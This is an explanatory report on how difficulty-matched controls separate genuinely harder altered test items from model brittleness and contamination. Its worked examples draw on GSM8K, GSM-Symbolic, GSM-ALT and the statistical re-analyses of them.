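# Difficulty-matched controls: telling harder test items from brittle models

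## Two explanations for a lower score on altered questions

An AI model may score lower on altered test questions than on the originals because the alterations made the questions harder, or because the model is brittle, meaning that it fails on changes that should not matter. A difficulty-matched control helps to distinguish these explanations by comparing the model's scores on the altered questions with its scores on other, equally hard questions, so that difficulty cannot explain any remaining gap.

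The questions come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to score models. One of the best known is GSM8K, a 2021 set of grade-school maths word problems. Its test portion has 1,319 questions, which require only the four basic operations of arithmetic. Because benchmarks like this are public, their questions can end up in models' training text, so a high score may partly reflect recall. Researchers check for this with perturbation tests, in which they change the names, numbers, wording or structure of an original item (a question as first published) to produce a perturbed item. The perturbation drop is accuracy on the original items minus accuracy on the perturbed items, in percentage points.

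Researchers usually treat the drop as evidence of how the model solves problems. *LastingBench* (2025) reports that models since replaced by newer ones scored notably lower on rephrased questions with the same meaning, and suggests that their original scores may have depended more on memorisation than on understanding. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) concludes from altered maths problems that models solve them "through memory and complex pattern matching", and Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took a similar view of 2024 models.

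These conclusions may be right, but a drop supports them only if the altered items are no harder than the originals. Some studies make the items harder on purpose. *RIDE* (2025) used a rewriting model to make 70 competition maths problems harder over several rounds, then reported the loss of accuracy as a measure of robustness. Most models scored lower, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking, but human contestants would presumably have scored lower too. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) presents altered problems that need harder skills as both a harder benchmark and a test for memorisation, but one score cannot serve both purposes without a further comparison. Other studies try to keep difficulty the same. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024), for example, requires altered logic puzzles to stay roughly as hard as the originals. Whether they do still needs checking,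 because small changes can affect a problem more than its designers intend.

### How a small change makes an item harder

Consider an invented problem:

> Nina has 38 marbles. Omar has 12 fewer marbles than Nina. How many marbles does Omar have?

The answer is 38 − 12 = 26. Finding it takes one solution step, meaning one operation or inference, and the subtraction requires no borrowing.

Suppose a researcher changes only the numbers, to 31 and 14. Both numbers still have two digits and the operation is the same, but 31 − 14 requires borrowing from the tens column. *Word problems* (Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues, 2015), a review of research on human solvers, reports that carrying, the equivalent demand in addition, has long been known to make sums harder for children and adults.

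Now suppose the researcher keeps the numbers and adds a sentence: "Omar then buys 3 bags of 8 marbles." The solution grows from one step to three. A solver who gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would answer the original question correctly 95% of the time and the altered one about 86% of the time, with the same reasoning ability.

A clause can also make a question harder without adding a step. "Five of Nina's marbles are blue" has no bearing on the answer, but the solver has to notice that, and people often don't. Irrelevant information raises pupils' error rates, and Daroczy and colleagues attribute part of this effect to pupils' belief that they must use every number in a word problem. They describe an experiment in which 97 first and second graders were told that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age. Of the 97, 76 used the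 numbers to produce an answer.

Even rewording, which looks like the most harmless change, can make a problem harder. "Omar has 12 fewer marbles than Nina" and "Nina has 12 more marbles than Omar" state the same fact. But if the problem gives Nina's total and asks for Omar's, the word "more" suggests addition when the solver needs to subtract. One study in the review by Daroczy and colleagues found about 13% more reversal errors, in which the solver performs the opposite operation, on problems with such misleading wording. *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* (2024) describes tests of language models on newly generated word problems that varied one feature at a time. Almost all the models, which included LLaMA2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo and are now old, did worse when the keyword pointed to the wrong operation. A perturbation test that replaced "fewer"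 with "more" in some problems would therefore have lowered the scores of those models, and of schoolchildren too.

These effects need not be additive. *The interaction of linguistic and arithmetic factors affects adult performance* reports that wording and arithmetic both contribute to the difficulty of word problems for adults, and that the two interact. A researcher who measures the effects of new numbers and new wording separately may therefore misjudge the effect of changing both.

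### Difficulty depends on the solver

In this report, an item's difficulty is how likely a given population of solvers is to fail it, so it is undefined until the population is specified. Some experiments find that misleading keywords slow down children but not adults, though the literature is inconsistent. If those experiments are right, the reworded marble problem is harder for eight-year-olds but no harder for adults.

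What makes a problem hard can also differ between children and models, and from one model to another. The 2024 study of cognitive biases found no carry effect in its models, although they shared the children's trouble with wording. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* describes an addition test on two small models from 2024. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each additional carry cut the odds of a correct answer by about a fifth, after accounting for the number of digits. For Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, the effect of carries was indistinguishable from zero. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that neither the number of carries nor the length of a carry chain fully orders arithmetic problems by difficulty for models. Some problems with long chains were easier than more varied problems with shorter chains. The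 classroom rule that more carries make a problem harder can therefore mislead a researcher who wants to match items for a model.

There are good reasons to expect such mismatches. Carrying digits and reading long sentences load a person's working memory. A model reads text as tokens, which may each cover several digits, and its training has usually included some phrasings far more often than others. Familiar phrasing can even make it do worse. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes altered versions of well-known puzzles that are easy for people but hard for models, including o1, o3 and R1, which newer systems have since overtaken. Every model did better when the researchers moved the same easy problems into a different context, which suggests that resemblance to the famous puzzles lowered their scores.

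Items can also be harder for people than for models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study of a 1,031-item national achievement test in Brazil, in which ten language models systematically underestimated the items' difficulty. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes a direct test for items that are hard for people and trivial for machines. It compares difficulty values from student field tests with values computed from the models' own right and wrong answers.

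Because difficulty is relative, brittleness cannot be defined by models' results alone. If models fail an item more often after a change, the item is by definition harder for models, and any failure could be attributed to difficulty. Brittleness is therefore defined as failure caused by a change that does not make the item harder for a solver who has the skill being tested. This definition requires the researcher to say what the skill is, and that choice can decide whether a model counts as brittle. In the blue marbles example, if the test is meant to measure subtraction, the irrelevant clause adds an auxiliary demand, which is something an item requires other than the skill being tested. If the test is meant to measure whether a solver can pick out the relevant facts, handling the clause is part of the skill, and the new item is a harder test of it. A model that fails because of the clause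 is clearly brittle only if solvers who have the skill do not fail because of it too.

### Splitting the drop

A researcher who can match items for difficulty can divide the perturbation drop into two parts:

perturbation drop = difficulty part + residual drop

The residual drop is the part of the perturbation drop that remains after controlling for difficulty. In an invented example, a model answers 84% of the original items correctly and 72% of the perturbed items, a drop of 12 points. It scores 75% on unfamiliar questions that are as hard as the perturbed items but not derived from the benchmark. Difficulty therefore accounts for 9 points, and the residual drop is 3.

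84 − 72 = (84 − 75) + (75 − 72)

12 = 9 + 3

Nine of the twelve points are due to difficulty, since the model loses them on any questions that hard. Only the residual three could be evidence of brittleness, so a report that attributed the whole drop to shallow problem solving would overstate the case fourfold.

The split is valid only if prior exposure did not inflate the 84%. Suppose the researcher also tries unfamiliar questions that are as hard as the originals, and the model scores only 80% on them. Four points of its original score then came from familiarity. Difficulty accounts for 80 − 75 = 5 points, and the part of the drop that difficulty doesn't explain rises from three points to seven. Without this additional set, a researcher could mistake the effect of lost familiarity for an increase in difficulty.

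With 400 questions in each set, a three-point gap between two independent sets is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Percentages also compress differences near the top and bottom of the range, which is one reason some researchers use statistical scales. Some papers report the loss relative to the original score, and on that measure the 12-point drop in the invented example becomes 14%.

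### Contamination and brittleness

Contamination and brittleness can produce the same residual drop, so measuring the drop accurately is not enough to identify its cause. Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. It raises the score on the original items and need not affect how the model handles anything else. Brittleness lowers the score on the perturbed items.

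Two more invented models both score 84% on the original items and 72% on perturbed items of equal difficulty. The first has memorised the answers to 43% of the originals and can work out 72% of the rest, but recall doesn't help it on the perturbed items. The second has seen none of the benchmark and can work out 84% of such questions, but it makes more mistakes when the phrasing is altered. New questions of the same difficulty, in ordinary phrasing, would distinguish the two, because the contaminated model would score 72% and the brittle one 84%.

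Contamination can raise scores substantially. In an experiment reported in *BeyondBench* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, directly on test items. Its score rose from 83.2% to 99.1% on GSM8K and from 52.4% to 97.8% on MATH, a harder set of maths problems. Almost any alteration to the questions would probably lower such high scores. The two causes can also occur together, and a third can be present as well. ICLR Blogposts points out that contamination and a mismatch between the old and new questions are not mutually exclusive explanations.

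A small drop does not prove that a model has the skill, either. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted all the nouns from a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. On MNLI, a widely used benchmark for this task, every system that answered directly kept between 36% and 72% of its above-chance performance, though human readers had found many such items difficult or impossible to label. Memorisation does not seem to explain this, because items whose text appeared in the training data of two of the models survived the deletion no better than other items, and the pattern recurred on newly written questions in the same style. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the models' remaining performance to shortcuts, such as negation words that hint at the answer and are still there once the nouns are deleted.

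Even a well-controlled comparison can leave the cause of a lower score unclear. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs factual documents and questions with fictitious versions of identical structure, and reports accuracy drops of up to 15.7% on the fictitious versions. The models rarely gave the real-world answer by mistake, so simple recall does not explain most of the errors.

The choice of items can also create a drop by itself. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) altered twenty problems that its model had already answered correctly. This selection favors lucky successes on the original problems but not on the altered ones.

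### What each control holds fixed

Researchers can build the matched comparison in several ways. Drawing the new numbers from the same range as the old ones keeps the operands the same size. Matching the number of solution steps, the sentence forms and the length of the text keeps the planning and reading demands the same. Allowing a calculator or similar tool removes auxiliary demands such as long arithmetic from both sets and leaves the skill under test. Researchers can also give both sets to people and compare items with equal human error rates, though items that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models. Instead of matching items in advance, they can use calibration, estimating each item's difficulty from the answers of many solvers and adjusting for it afterwards. Newly written questions rule out prior exposure, since no model has seen them, but their writers must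 still show that they are as hard as the items they are compared with.

Each of these leaves something else free to vary. For example, 31 − 14 requires borrowing and 38 − 12 does not, even though the numbers come from the same range.

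## Matching the size of the numbers

The 2024 benchmark GSM-Symbolic changes the names and numbers in GSM8K questions but keeps the solution steps. Language models scored lower on the altered questions, and the paper took this as a sign that they do not reason logically. Critics replied that many of the new numbers were larger than the old ones, so some of the drop could come from harder arithmetic.

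### The benchmark and the reported drop

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from the GSM8K test set into templates by replacing the names and numbers with placeholders. They set a range of allowed values for each placeholder and added conditions to keep the questions sensible, such as divisibility, so that the answer is a whole number. They then filled each template 50 times with different values, producing 5,000 perturbed items that they treated as 50 versions of one 100-question test. They read ten samples from each template by hand and reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

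The tests covered 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier and since overtaken by newer ones. Each prompt contained eight solved examples and an instruction to think step by step. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling does not explain differences between versions. The exception was OpenAI's o1 models, which did not allow this setting.

Most models scored lower on the new questions. Google's Gemma2-9b-it fell from 87.0% on the originals to 79.1%. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, and its older Phi-2 from 53.0% to 41.4%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about the same, at 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the new questions. Scores also varied among the 50 versions, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some GSM8K questions had leaked into the models' training data. Because new numbers lowered scores more than new names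 alone, they also argue that the models match patterns instead of following the logic of a problem. However, unlike new names, new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

### The sampling ranges

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this objection in detail in their ICLR Blogposts article on rigorous evaluation. They did not have the full set of templates, so they examined the one that Mirzadeh and colleagues had published as an example. In the original question, a woman gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, and the solver must find how many balls are in the tube. The answer is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14.

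| Quantity | Original value | GSM-Symbolic range | Range proposed by Ivanova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5–100 | 4–40 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5–100 | 1–20 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5–100 | 1–20 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85–200 | 4–40 |
| All toys | 62 | 100–500 | 10–100 |

The original total and answer both lie outside their ranges, so this template can never produce the question it came from. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe checking that the original values satisfy each template's conditions, but in this example the check evidently did not cover the ranges. If all values within a range are equally likely, the total averages about 300, nearly five times the original. Under the proposed ranges it averages roughly 65.

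One of the resulting variants has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in all, so the answer is 90. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reproduce the answer from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small model from 2023. The model added the three known quantities and got 158 instead of 148, then subtracted 238 from 158 to get −80, and ended with the claim that the problem contained an error. The wrong sum is an arithmetic slip that the original numbers make less likely. The reversed subtraction has nothing to do with the size of the numbers, so a single wrong answer can contain both kinds of failure.

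To estimate how much the ranges matter, Ivanova and colleagues used their addition test, in which extra carries hurt Llama-3-8B but had no clear effect on Phi-3.5-mini. To about 3,000 answers from each model they fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, meaning the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The fitted equations were:

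Phi-3.5-mini: log-odds = 3.95 − 0.257 × (digits in both numbers) − 0.023 × (carries)

Llama-3-8B: log-odds = 7.35 − 0.417 × (digits in both numbers) − 0.213 × (carries)

Phi-3.5-mini's log-odds of correctly adding two two-digit numbers with one carry are about 2.90, a 95% chance. With two three-digit numbers, they fall to about 2.38, or 92%. Llama-3-8B starts much higher, so going from two to three digits lowers its chance only from 99.6% to 99.0%.

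The toy question needs three operations. Ivanova and colleagues treated the final subtraction as an addition of the same size, drew 512 sets of values from each set of ranges, and multiplied the three success chances together. This gave Phi-3.5-mini an 82.1% chance of getting all the arithmetic right under the published ranges and 86.6% under their own ranges. For Llama-3-8B, the chances were 98.2% and 99.0%.

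For Phi-3.5-mini, the difference of 4.5 points is close to the reported drop of 5.9, as Ivanova and colleagues point out. This is weak evidence about the whole benchmark because it comes from one of 100 templates, and the other 99 may have better ranges. The regression may also overstate how often the model makes arithmetic errors when solving a problem. Under the proposed ranges, which are close to the original numbers, it predicts that arithmetic errors alone would limit Phi-3.5-mini to 86.6% on a three-step question. The model scored 88% on the original questions. Some of those need fewer steps, but the prediction still leaves little room for the other mistakes models make. The estimate does show that the same widening of ranges can lower one model's score by several points and barely affect another's.

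### The arithmetic check

Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their ranges in an appendix. They wanted to keep the numbers close to the originals, but had to widen the ranges to get enough usable questions because many combinations of values break a template's conditions. They found that GSM-Symbolic has fewer one-digit and two-digit final answers than the GSM8K test set and more three-digit ones. In their view, "the range of numbers does not increase significantly", and most answers have fewer than five digits.

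They then tested whether models can handle numbers of that size. They asked Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium at least 1,000 simple questions, such as "What is x plus y?", for each operation and answer length. Both models were nearly perfect at addition and subtraction up to four digits and very accurate at multiplication and division. They did not test Phi-3.5-mini, for which Ivanova and colleagues estimated the larger effect.

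Mirzadeh and colleagues provide their most useful evidence by checking the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote while solving the problems. On GSM8K, 98.9% of the equations were correct, and on GSM-Symbolic 98.3% were. They conclude that arithmetic is unlikely to explain the drops in accuracy they found when they also added clauses to the questions. That conclusion looks sound, because those drops were large and the numbers in those questions were about as long as in GSM-Symbolic. The equation check does not show how much arithmetic contributes to the smaller drop on GSM-Symbolic itself.

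A gap of 0.6 points per equation sounds negligible, but it compounds over the steps of a solution. As an illustration, with four independent equations per problem, the chance of getting all four right is:

GSM8K: 0.989⁴ = 0.957

GSM-Symbolic: 0.983⁴ = 0.934

The difference is 2.3 percentage points per problem. With six equations it would be 3.4 points. If wrong equations tend to cluster in the same problems, the true difference is smaller.

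The size of the numbers is probably not the only thing that changed in these equations. On three-digit equations alone, Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy was 99.3% on GSM8K and 97.6% on GSM-Symbolic, perhaps because the GSM-Symbolic equations involved more carrying or different operations. Matching the two sets only by digit count would not account for this part of the difference.

The illustrative 2.3 points are less than a third of the 7.9-point drop published for Gemma2-9b-it, but the published table is not a safe basis for the comparison. It gives the same GSM-Symbolic score, 79.1% with a standard deviation of 2.99, for Gemma2-9b-it and for Gemma2-9b, the base version without the training to follow instructions. The same kind of repetition appears in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. It produces two odd results, in which Gemma-7b seems to lose 24.4 points on the new questions and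 Llama3-8b seems to gain 13.6.

The new run of the benchmark by Długosz and colleagues suggests that the instruction-tuned model's score ended up in both rows. In their run, the base Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants, so the 24-point loss disappeared, and the base Llama3-8b lost 7.6 points instead of gaining 13.6. Gemma2-9b-it fell 3.4 points, from 86.0% to 82.6%, while its base version fell 7.9. The illustrative loss from arithmetic is about two thirds of that 3.4-point drop. This fraction is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different runs and the drop is itself uncertain with 100 original questions, but it is still very different from "less than a third".

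The repeated rows also affect a test that Ivanova and colleagues ran on the published scores. Testing each model separately, they found a statistically significant difference between the original and new questions for only four of the 25 models. Phi-2, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Gemma-7b did worse on the new questions, and Llama3-8b did better. Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b are the models with the odd results, which leaves Phi-2 and Mistral. When Ivanova and colleagues instead compared small groups of roughly independent models, they found what they call weak evidence of a general decline.

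### Adjusting for digit load

Długosz and colleagues had the question-level answers that the earlier critics lacked, so they could test the effect of number size across the whole benchmark. They ran 20 of the 25 models, leaving out OpenAI's four and one Microsoft model that they could not get to work on their hardware. The overall decline was reproducible: 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop was 5.3 points, close to the 5.9 in the published table for the same models. Scores for individual models differed more from the published ones, in one case by 27 points. Długosz and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes in model versions, but the largest differences are all in base models from the repeated rows.

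They measure the size of the numbers in a question with a quantity called γ, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the integers that the question writes in digits:

γ = log₁₀(n₁) + log₁₀(n₂) + … 

Each additional digit in a number raises γ by about one. The original toy question uses the numbers 31, 8, 9 and 62, so its γ is 1.49 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 1.79 = 5.14. The variant uses 71, 47, 30 and 238, so its γ is 7.38. Długosz and colleagues chose this measure because models split longer numbers into more pieces and because large numbers are probably rarer in training text.

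To check whether the numbers had really grown, Długosz and colleagues compared all the integers in the 100 original questions with all those in the 5,000 variants. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.12, so at some size the share of numbers at or below it was 12 percentage points higher in the originals than in the variants. They report that such a gap would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001). The p-value is probably too small, because the 50 variants of a template are not independent samples, but this does not affect the size of the gap. They present the result as contradicting Mirzadeh and colleagues' claim. Mirzadeh and colleagues looked at final answers rather than numbers in the question text, but both groups found a shift towards longer numbers.

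Długosz and colleagues then fitted two mixed-effects models for each language model. A mixed-effects model is a regression that gives each question its own baseline difficulty while estimating effects shared by all questions. Here the baseline belongs to the template, because an original question and its 50 variants have the same structure and are likely to be easy or hard together. In the notation that statisticians use for such models, the basic version is:

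Correct ~ Variant + (1 | Id)

"Correct" records whether the model got a question right, "Variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for an altered one, and "(1 | Id)" gives each template its own baseline. The log-odds of a correct answer are the sum of an overall average, the template's baseline, and, if the question is a variant, a fixed amount. If that amount is reliably negative, the variants are harder for the model than the originals.

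The adjusted version adds the size of the numbers, with the average subtracted:

Correct ~ Variant + γ + (1 | Id)

The coefficient on γ now accounts for the part of the drop associated with larger numbers. The coefficient on "Variant" estimates what remains, which in this report's terms is a residual drop after a control for number size, on the log-odds scale.

Długosz and colleagues used a bootstrap to judge how reliable the coefficients are. They drew templates at random with replacement, refitted the regression to the questions from those templates, and repeated this 2,000 times. The spread of the estimates gives a confidence interval. They resampled templates rather than single questions because the benchmark contains only 100 independent problems, however many variants each one has. They first used a quicker method that fits the regression once, but the fitting sometimes failed to converge.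 An earlier version of the paper counted ten models with a significant drop, and the bootstrap reduced the number to eight.

Those eight models had the following results with the original prompt. An odds ratio below 1 means the model had lower odds of success on the variants, and a p-value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Odds ratio, basic | Odds ratio, adjusted for γ | p-value, adjusted |
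|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | < 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.239 |
| gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.133 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.207 |

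Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop, fewer than the original paper implied, and only phi-2 remains after correcting for testing 20 models at once. But a drop that is not significant may still be real. With only 100 original questions per model, the test can easily miss a drop of four or five points. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower, which suggests a real decline. That evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions and many belong to the same families.

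After adjusting for γ, the drop was no longer statistically significant for four of the eight models (Phi-3.5-mini, gemma-2b, gemma-7b-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct). Number size does not account for the drop in the other four, and for gemma-2-9b and Llama-3-8B the adjusted estimate is slightly further from 1 than the basic one. Nor does γ fully explain the drop in the first four, whose adjusted odds ratios are all still well below 1. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59, about half of the way to no effect on the log-odds scale. gemma-2b's moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, less than a fifth of the way, but that was enough for its p-value to cross the significance threshold.

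The adjustment confirms that models differ in their sensitivity to number size. Phi-3.5-mini's odds of success fell by about a quarter for each additional unit of γ. At that rate, going from the original toy question to the variant with 238 toys would cut its odds roughly in half, lowering an 87% chance of a correct answer to about 77%. For gemma-2-9b and Llama-3-8B, the effect of γ was indistinguishable from zero. The instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B lost 7.1 points in the new run. That loss is not quite significant, but it is far larger than the 0.8 points Ivanova and colleagues had estimated for its arithmetic on the toy question.

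### Changing the prompt

Długosz and colleagues also tested the eight models with four other prompts to find out why they did worse on the variants. All four use the same eight example problems as the original prompt but present the solutions differently. A simple natural-language prompt rewords the solutions, and a structured one sorts them under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". With the two code prompts, one simple and one structured in the same way, the model has to write a Python function, which an interpreter runs so that the model does not have to do the arithmetic.

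With the code prompts, the effect of γ disappeared for all eight models, which supports the idea that γ was measuring arithmetic difficulty. The drop itself was no longer significant for any model with the structured code prompt. With the simple code prompt, only Phi-3.5-mini still had a borderline effect, a drop of 4.4 points.

Phi-2 is the clearest case. Its 20-point drop on the original prompt was the largest of all, and adjusting for γ in the regression barely reduced it. With the simple code prompt, which uses an interpreter, phi-2 scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants, so the drop disappeared. The two controls may give different results because γ is a poor measure of arithmetic difficulty, or because writing code changes more than the arithmetic. Phi-2 gave no answer to many questions with the original prompt, and with no other. In one answer, to a problem about six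 hours of car hire, it kept doubling the hourly charge past the fortieth hour. A Python function with a fixed set of variables may prevent failures like these, which have little to do with the size of the numbers.

The disappearance of a drop can also be misleading when the scores on the originals have collapsed. With the simple natural-language prompt, the base Llama-3-8B scored 21.0% on the originals, down from 55.0%, and returned many empty answers. Its drop was no longer significant, but a model that fails most of the originals has little room to score lower on the variants. With the same prompt, Phi-3.5-mini's drop shrank from 7.6 points to 0.2, mainly because its score fell by 14 points on the originals and by about 7 on the variants. The scores would look like this if the familiar wording of the original prompt had helped the model recall the originals, but also if the model were simply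 sensitive to format.

The drops for gemma-2-9b and Mathstral appeared only with the original prompt and remained after the adjustment for γ. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues find is that the models reproduce patterns from their training data, though they say they cannot rule out extreme sensitivity to formatting.

The study has other limits. All the models are old, open-weight and under 30 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger or newer systems. The measure γ is crude because it leaves out fractions, decimals and numbers written as words, and does not distinguish sums with carries from sums without, or addition from multiplication. It also counts only the numbers in the question, but models make most of their mistakes on intermediate results, which can differ greatly in length between questions with the same γ. The adjusted drop is therefore best read as the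 part that γ does not capture, which may still be partly due to arithmetic.

### Widening the ranges on purpose

GSM-ALT, a dataset that Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, built from GSM8K, varies the size of the numbers deliberately. Its makers wrote templates for 250 questions and generated 1,000 "easy" variants of each, with replacement values from 1 to 99, and 1,000 "hard" variants, with values from 1 to 9,999. They tested six models, all now old. Accuracy fell in every case:

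| Model | Originals (%) | Easy, 1–99 (%) | Hard, 1–9,999 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 88.0 | 64.6 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8b-Instruct | 90.8 | 73.6 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70b-Instruct | 97.2 | 88.8 | 52.1 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct-v0.3 | 62.0 | 37.3 | 19.4 |
| Deepseek-math-7b-rl | 96.4 | 80.8 | 46.7 |
| Wizardmath-7b-v1.1 | 86.8 | 62.9 | 34.7 |

The comparison between the easy and hard sets is cleaner because both consist of new questions from the same templates, so neither has an advantage from prior exposure. The models lost an average of 32 points when the range of numbers widened. Larger numbers caused that loss, but a researcher who saw only the originals and the hard set could mistake it for a failure to reason.

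The comparison between the originals and the easy set is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues describe the easy range as similar to GSM8K's, and they conclude from the drop that models are weak even on numbers of familiar size. One of their own examples casts doubt on the match. A shopper buys 5 kg of apples at $2 per kilogram and 3 packs of sugar that cost $1 less than a kilogram of apples, so the answer is 5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 13. Suppose the easy range gives 47 kg at $83, and 68 packs that cost $29 less. The solver then needs 47 × 83 = 3,901, 83 − 29 = 54, 54 × 68 = 3,672 and a final sum of 7,573. Every number in the question lies between 1 and 99, but a problem a child could do mentally now needs two long multiplications. The 250 originals also come from GSM8K's training set, which developers may have used to train their models, so part of the drop could also occur because the models had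 seen the originals but not the altered versions.

Yang and colleagues automatically separated calculation errors from reasoning errors. A second language model rewrote each wrong solution with the template's variables in place of the numbers, and they compared the resulting formula with the correct one. If the formula was right, they counted the mistake as a calculation error. Otherwise they counted it as a reasoning error, even if the solution also contained calculation mistakes. In a manual check of 300 wrong solutions, the rewriting was accurate for about 96% of calculation errors but only 79% of reasoning errors, so the split is approximate.

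On average, calculation errors rose from 3% of all solutions on the originals to 18% on the easy set and 45% on the hard set. Reasoning errors rose from 10% to 14% and then 19%. Calculation errors make up about four fifths of the increase from the originals to the hard set. The remaining fifth may reflect brittleness, because the correct formula does not depend on the numbers. Długosz and colleagues cite a similar result from GSM-Ranges, a benchmark with a wider range of numbers, where larger numbers also harmed the reasoning.

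Not all of these reasoning errors are clear evidence of brittleness, because new numbers can change how a sentence reads. In one GSM-ALT template, a laundromat charges a fixed amount "for a washer", and the solver must multiply that amount by the number of loads. Llama-3.1-70b did this in an easy variant with a charge of $50 and 23 loads. In a hard variant the washer costs $5,274, and the model treated the amount as a one-time payment. It failed all 1,000 hard variants of this question, and the automatic method classed 855 of the failures as reasoning errors. Yang and colleagues suggest that longer numbers, which take up more tokens, change the model's output. A simpler explanation for this question is that $5,274 sounds like the price of a washing machine, and a person might read it that way too. Yang and colleagues accept that some of their variants are unrealistic, but after checking a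 sample of solutions they believe this rarely affects the reasoning.

New numbers therefore have to match the originals in more than range. The template should be able to produce the original question. Each intermediate result should have as many digits as in the original, with similar carrying and borrowing, and the quantities should remain plausible. These restrictions leave few usable combinations for some templates, which is why Mirzadeh and colleagues widened their ranges. Yang and colleagues had the same problem and found duplicate questions in 158 of their 250 templates. But a researcher does not need 50 variants of every question, because the score on the originals rests on one question per template, and adding variants does not reduce that score's uncertainty. Using five closely matched variants per template would lose little precision and would avoid most of the dispute about number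 size.

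## Matching solution steps, wording and length

An altered question may need more solution steps, use harder wording or be longer than the original, even when its numbers match those of the original. Researchers can hold these features fixed by writing variants that keep every calculation of the original. They can also compare altered questions only with originals that have the same number of steps and a similar length, or include both quantities in a regression.

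### What an extra step costs

Adding steps lowers a solver's score even if its success rate per step stays constant, as the marble example showed. At 97% per step, the chance of solving a whole problem is:

Four steps: 0.97⁴ = 0.885

Six steps: 0.97⁶ = 0.833

A perturbation that turned four-step questions into six-step ones would therefore lower this solver's accuracy by 5.2 points, even if the solver were not brittle. The drop would be about two points at a success rate of 99% per step, and 12.5 points at 90%. A weaker model can thus show a much larger drop than a stronger one only because its success rate per step is lower.

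GSM-Symbolic makes it possible to test this constant-rate prediction. Besides their main set, Mirzadeh and colleagues built three others: one with a clause removed from each question, one with a clause added, and one with two clauses added. In one template, the solver must find the cost of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after 10 minutes. The first added clause lowers the price again, to $0.30, after 25 minutes. The second gives a 25% discount on bills over $10.

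If every clause adds the same number of steps, each one should multiply the score by the same factor. Gemma2-27b-it scored 88.3% on the main set and 80.7% with one added clause, a factor of 0.914. A second clause should have lowered its score to 80.7 × 0.914 = 73.8%, but it scored 63.4%. The table shows the scores of eight models, with a prediction calculated the same way for each. All eight models are from 2024 and have since been overtaken.

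| Model | One clause fewer (%) | Main set (%) | One clause more (%) | Two clauses more (%) | Predicted for two more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27b-it | 90.2 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 73.8 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.6 | 82.5 | 75.8 | 53.1 | 69.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 51.1 |
| Mathstral-7b | 82.9 | 74.0 | 57.4 | 35.5 | 44.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 71.7 |
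| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 92.9 |
| o1-mini | 94.9 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 94.1 |
| o1-preview | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 98.2 |

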